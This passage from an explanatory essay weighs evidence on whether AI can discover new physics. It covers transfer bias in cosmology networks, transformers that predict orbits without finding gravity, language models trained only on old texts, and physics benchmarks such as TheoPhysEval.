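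Finally, the study provides little evidence about neutrinos as light as the real ones probably are, because even its lowest typical error on Mν is about three times the smallest total mass that oscillation experiments allow. If fine-tuning covered only masses up to 0.2 eV instead of 1 eV, the error in the old rule for σ8 would be at most about a fifth as large, and the loss on σ8 might disappear. But the mass signal would shrink too, so a small leftover error in σ8 could still hide it. In one analysis, Saoulis and colleagues used a more realistic range of 0.06 to 0.14 eV, but their networks learned nothing about the mass.

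## What does the study mean for hopes that AI will discover new physics?

The networks in the cosmology study only estimate parameters that people have already named. Whether AI can find effects or laws that nobody has proposed is a broader question, and most of the evidence on it comes from very different models.

### Three views

Optimists expect AI to speed up discovery by letting physicists test many more theories. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) makes this case for particle physics. Particle theorists build a model from a few principles, then calculate whether it reproduces known results. According to the blueprint, AI agents will help at every stage, at a scale and speed not possible before. It also describes the reverse approach, in which AI analyses large datasets to infer which theories could have produced them.

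The best argument for this view is that long calculations hold physicists back. The theorist Juan Maldacena finds that AI helps with "calculations that in the past were maybe too long" (quoted in Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*). Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin keeps AI agents running almost 24 hours a day.

Sceptics think that a model trained on existing physics will mostly reproduce it. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes the strongest position, in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from Einstein's description of discovery, in which a scientist jumps from experience to axioms and then deduces their consequences. Zahavy argues that large language models (LLMs) are good at generalising from many examples and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the jump. His best example is general relativity.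 Einstein had too few observations to generalise from, and nobody can deduce axioms, because deduction starts from them.

Bayer's position lies between these two. Bayer told Gizmodo that transfer learning can give AI "a powerful head start" and let cosmologists test many more ideas, but that people need to understand what a model has carried over from one setting to another. Bayer finds the negative transfer fascinating because the model "is not failing randomly". If a network goes wrong where a new effect resembles a familiar one, a physicist who knows the degeneracies can predict where to check.

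The three views partly overlap. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work of general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. The views differ mainly on whether AI can supply the assumptions too.

### Does the failure extend to large models?

Pre-training gives both the small cosmology network and a large language model rules that later examples adjust but do not erase. The two differ in most other respects.

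Even a modest language model has billions of adjustable numbers, thousands of times as many as the cosmology network, but size alone would not have prevented the negative transfer. A bigger network pre-trained on the same universes would have learned the same rule for σ8, perhaps more precisely.

Breadth of training matters more. If a language model's training data includes the physics literature, it contains many descriptions of massive neutrinos, f(R) gravity and the degeneracy between Mν and σ8, so the extensions in the study are not new physics for that model. The equivalent of a missing neutrino mass would be an effect that no physicist has described.

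A language model can also reason in writing. It can list several explanations for low small-scale power, work out what each predicts, and compare them, whereas the cosmology network produces its estimates in a single pass. When used as an agent, it can also write and run a simulation of each explanation. This would probably prevent the mistake in the neutrino test, where the right explanation is well known, but it helps less when the model doesn't think of the right explanation.

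The study is weak evidence about large models. It cannot show how often a model with broader training and the ability to test alternatives would be misled.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a larger network to test more directly whether learning to predict planetary orbits leads to physical law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next position in 10 million sequences from simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers, and its R² was above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen.

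Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to estimate the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's estimates followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. For five different samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

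The comparison was somewhat unequal because the orbits reveal very little about one of the two masses in the formula. A light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, just as heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. But the orbits do reveal the distance, so this limitation doesn't easily explain why distance is missing from three of the formulas.

Gravity was the same in both stages of this experiment, whereas in the neutrino study the physics changed. The network had found a way to predict orbits without using a force law.

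Another test by Vafa and colleagues is more like the neutrino result. They trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned them on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the arrangement of pieces. One score measured whether a network gave different answers for different boards. Pre-training lowered this score for all five types of network, from 0.84 to 0.62 for the transformer. A network that answers erratically can also score well on this measure, but the transformer's score for treating identical boards alike hardly changed, so it probably did become worse at telling boards apart. The pre-trained networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. This grouping doesn't hurt predictions of legal moves, but it discards differences that a new task may need.

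In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied directly in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing the failure with gravity to the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances.

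Liu and colleagues made three changes: they gave the network continuous coordinates, added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up, and limited how much of the orbit's past the network could use. The network developed an internal representation of Newton's force when it was restricted to the recent past, but with a longer history it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done.

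Newton's law makes a short view sufficient. If the sun is at the origin and **r** is the planet's position, then over a short time step Δt

**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − GM **r**(now) Δt² / r³,

where M is the sun's mass. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one, provided that the network uses the force, which is the last term. A network that sees only a couple of points cannot fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to find another method.

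This reply weakens the claim that such networks are inherently unable to find physical laws. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for when they restricted the network to the immediate past. Their assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past holds for much of physics. Someone searching for an unknown law would still have to decide which assumptions to build in, without a known law like Newton's to check the result against.

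### Models that have read only old texts

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, summarising a report in *Nature*, describes several attempts to build such models and concludes that AI is still some way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

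Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900. Hla then gave it observations that later led to quantum theory, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. In one answer, the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, an idea close to Einstein's light quanta. But most of its answers failed, imitating the language of old physics.

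Hla also trained versions of the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to reason about observations that contradict 19th-century physics. One version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on a physics test, according to its model card, which lists a later version as the best. Even a high score would not mean that the model had made a discovery alone, because whoever chooses the photoelectric effect as a prompt already knows that it matters.

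A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion adjustable numbers. According to *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026), Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. Science and Technology Daily reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Later material can enter such training data because archives contain misdated documents and digitisation can mix newer text into old texts.

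Such leaks are hard to rule out. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to test models' knowledge of the periods before and after their cut-off dates. In models trained on historical text, that knowledge generally stopped at the cut-off date, but according to the paper, passing the test does not prove that nothing leaked. A few stray pages from a later textbook might be enough to spoil a test involving general relativity.

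A failure is also hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than is available for training today's leading models, so a model trained only on that text will probably be weaker at reasoning in general. It may fail to reach general relativity because it cannot make Einstein's conceptual leap, or because it could not follow the mathematics even with help.

Another way to keep a model from relying on a memorized answer is to disguise the question. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter language model had to identify which of two explanations reinterpreted existing ideas. One pair was relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's version of the ether, the medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Another was dark energy and grey dust, two explanations for why distant supernovae look faint.

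| What the model saw | Correct answers, all five episodes | Dark energy or dust |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 87% | 67% |
| Disguised names, with figures for how well each explanation fits | 48% | 42% |
| Disguised names, without those figures | 53% | 50% |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the model's success with real names seems to have come from memory. It still identified relativity every time when the names were disguised, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. But the test covered only five episodes, two of them invented as controls, and used a small model from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

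### Why calculating differs from finding a contradiction

The best models are now extremely good at calculating within a known theory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, solved 49 of them for about $116 in total. Without web search, it solved 46.

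Astra did better than Chandra and colleagues first thought. According to Kagan-Kans, they had put its score at nearly 90%. When they gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies pointed to errors in the solutions instead. The experts checked and agreed. Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now uses Astra to check one old paper a day and gets a comment on nearly every one.

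Benchmarks may have understated AI models' physics abilities for some time. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a preprint in which physicists at Yale and elsewhere re-examined 250 answers that graders had marked wrong on six physics tests. Only 12 contained a physics error by the model.

These results count against a crude version of the sceptical view, in which a model can only repeat what experts have written. They don't settle whether a model can recognise that a theory itself is wrong. The orbit of Mercury shows the difference. Its closest point to the sun moves slowly around the sky, and a physicist who wants to explain this has to do four things:

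1. Calculate what the accepted theory predicts. In Newtonian gravity, the pull of the other planets moves the point by about 532 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree).
2. Decide whether a mismatch is real. Astronomers observe about 575 arcseconds, and the missing 43 could have come from poor measurements or an error in the calculation.
3. Choose what to change. The cause could be an unseen planet, a wrong mass for Venus, or a wrong law of gravity.
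4. Calculate what the new theory predicts.

General relativity gives the extra shift per orbit, in radians, as

Δφ = 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where M is the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (strictly, half its long axis) and e its departure from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.10 arcseconds per orbit. With 415 orbits in a century, the total is 43.

TheoPhysEval tests the first and last of these steps. Someone had already chosen the theory and the question, and each problem had one correct answer. Chandra and colleagues describe most of their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. In the second and third steps, physicists can't rely on a theory to determine which answer is correct, and they may have to question the theory that makes the calculation possible.

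Astra failed only one problem, which involved the third kind of step, working backwards from data. It had to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, and no other model managed this either. One problem is too few to show a general weakness, and this one involved some play on the meaning of its terms. Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers also have to work out the physics behind imprecise data.

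Chandra and colleagues also think, from their own experience, that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when stuck. They have not measured this and acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences. As of October 2026, they knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by autonomous agents.

Mathematics gives more reason for optimism. Chandra and colleagues point out that agents have solved important open problems there, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. AI also refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-authored the orbit experiment, called that result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, although it combined them with ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's claim that language models are structurally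 incapable of a jump therefore looks too strong. But physicists can't stop at checking an argument against its premises, as mathematicians can with a proof, because they need observations to find out whether the premises are true.

### Has AI found unexpected patterns in physical data?

AI has found some new patterns, but the known examples fall well short of a new fundamental law. In *AI Is Designing Bizarre New Physics Experiments That Actually Work*, Ananthaswamy (2025) describes programs that recovered symmetries from Large Hadron Collider data. Physicists already knew these symmetries, which are central to relativity, so the result showed only that the method works. In another case, AI produced a new equation for how dark matter clumps, but it used simulated dark matter, so the equation describes the consequences of known physics in a new way.

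In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list protein folding and weather prediction as AI successes in finding new solutions, and the dark matter formula as a success in finding new equations. For new frameworks, they put a question mark in place of an AI example.

They also see a trend away from explicit laws. Early programs searched for formulas, whereas many of the most prominent recent systems predict well without giving one. In their account, this reflects what researchers have chosen to reward, so it could change. They think AI would need to learn to ask good questions and pursue a risky hypothesis long enough to test it before it could produce a serious rival to ΛCDM.

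A network that predicts well could still reveal a pattern that the accepted theory misses, but its internal rule for that pattern might be no more meaningful than the force laws in the orbit experiment.

### Can people check what a model carries over?

Bayer's advice is easy to follow with a small network, because researchers can compare it with one trained from scratch. Nobody can do this for a leading language model, because training a version without any physics would take enormous computing power, and that version might not understand the question. The historical models are an attempt at such a comparison, with the drawbacks described above.

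Physicists can instead judge the model's output, which is simple if the output is a formula or a prediction they can test, but harder if they can't follow the reasoning. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that physicists don't understand. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen expects such solutions in the near future and calls the prospect a "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He thinks new tools, possibly AI themselves, could break the solutions into manageable pieces.

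Some evidence suggests that people can learn from a network. Newsroom America describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind had chess grandmasters study concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, by solving puzzles. They got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the concepts, though it was hard to tell how fully. Chess players can quickly find out whether a lesson was right, but cosmologists might not discover that a concept is misleading until the next large survey.

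### Physicists also start from what they know

Gizmodo's article compares the network's bias with that of human scientists, and history offers an example. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had said. When Mercury's orbit also failed to match Newtonian gravity, Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, near the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, so the explanation that had worked for Uranus delayed the right one for Mercury.

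The ether is another example. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether and assumed something hid its effects. Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink just enough to cancel the expected signal. In its final form, his theory predicted the same measurements as Einstein's special relativity, so the two were fully degenerate and no analysis of those measurements could have chosen between them. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because it needed no ether.

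Prior convictions can also help. In his newsletter, The Ruffian, Ian Leslie discusses Zahavy's point that Kepler was guided by a Neoplatonic belief in the sun's central place, and adds that Michael Faraday looked for unity among the forces of nature partly for religious reasons. These beliefs did not come from the data, but they led both scientists to explanations that the data alone did not suggest, though other people with equally strong convictions were wrong.

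The comparison with the cosmology network is loose, since the network has no convictions and cannot consider a different theory. A scientific community might be a closer parallel. Physicists disagree, and a few keep working on ideas that most of their colleagues reject. But thousands of agents running on the same language model share the same training, so they may all overlook the same possibility. To test many theories with AI, physicists may need models that start from different assumptions as well as more computing power.
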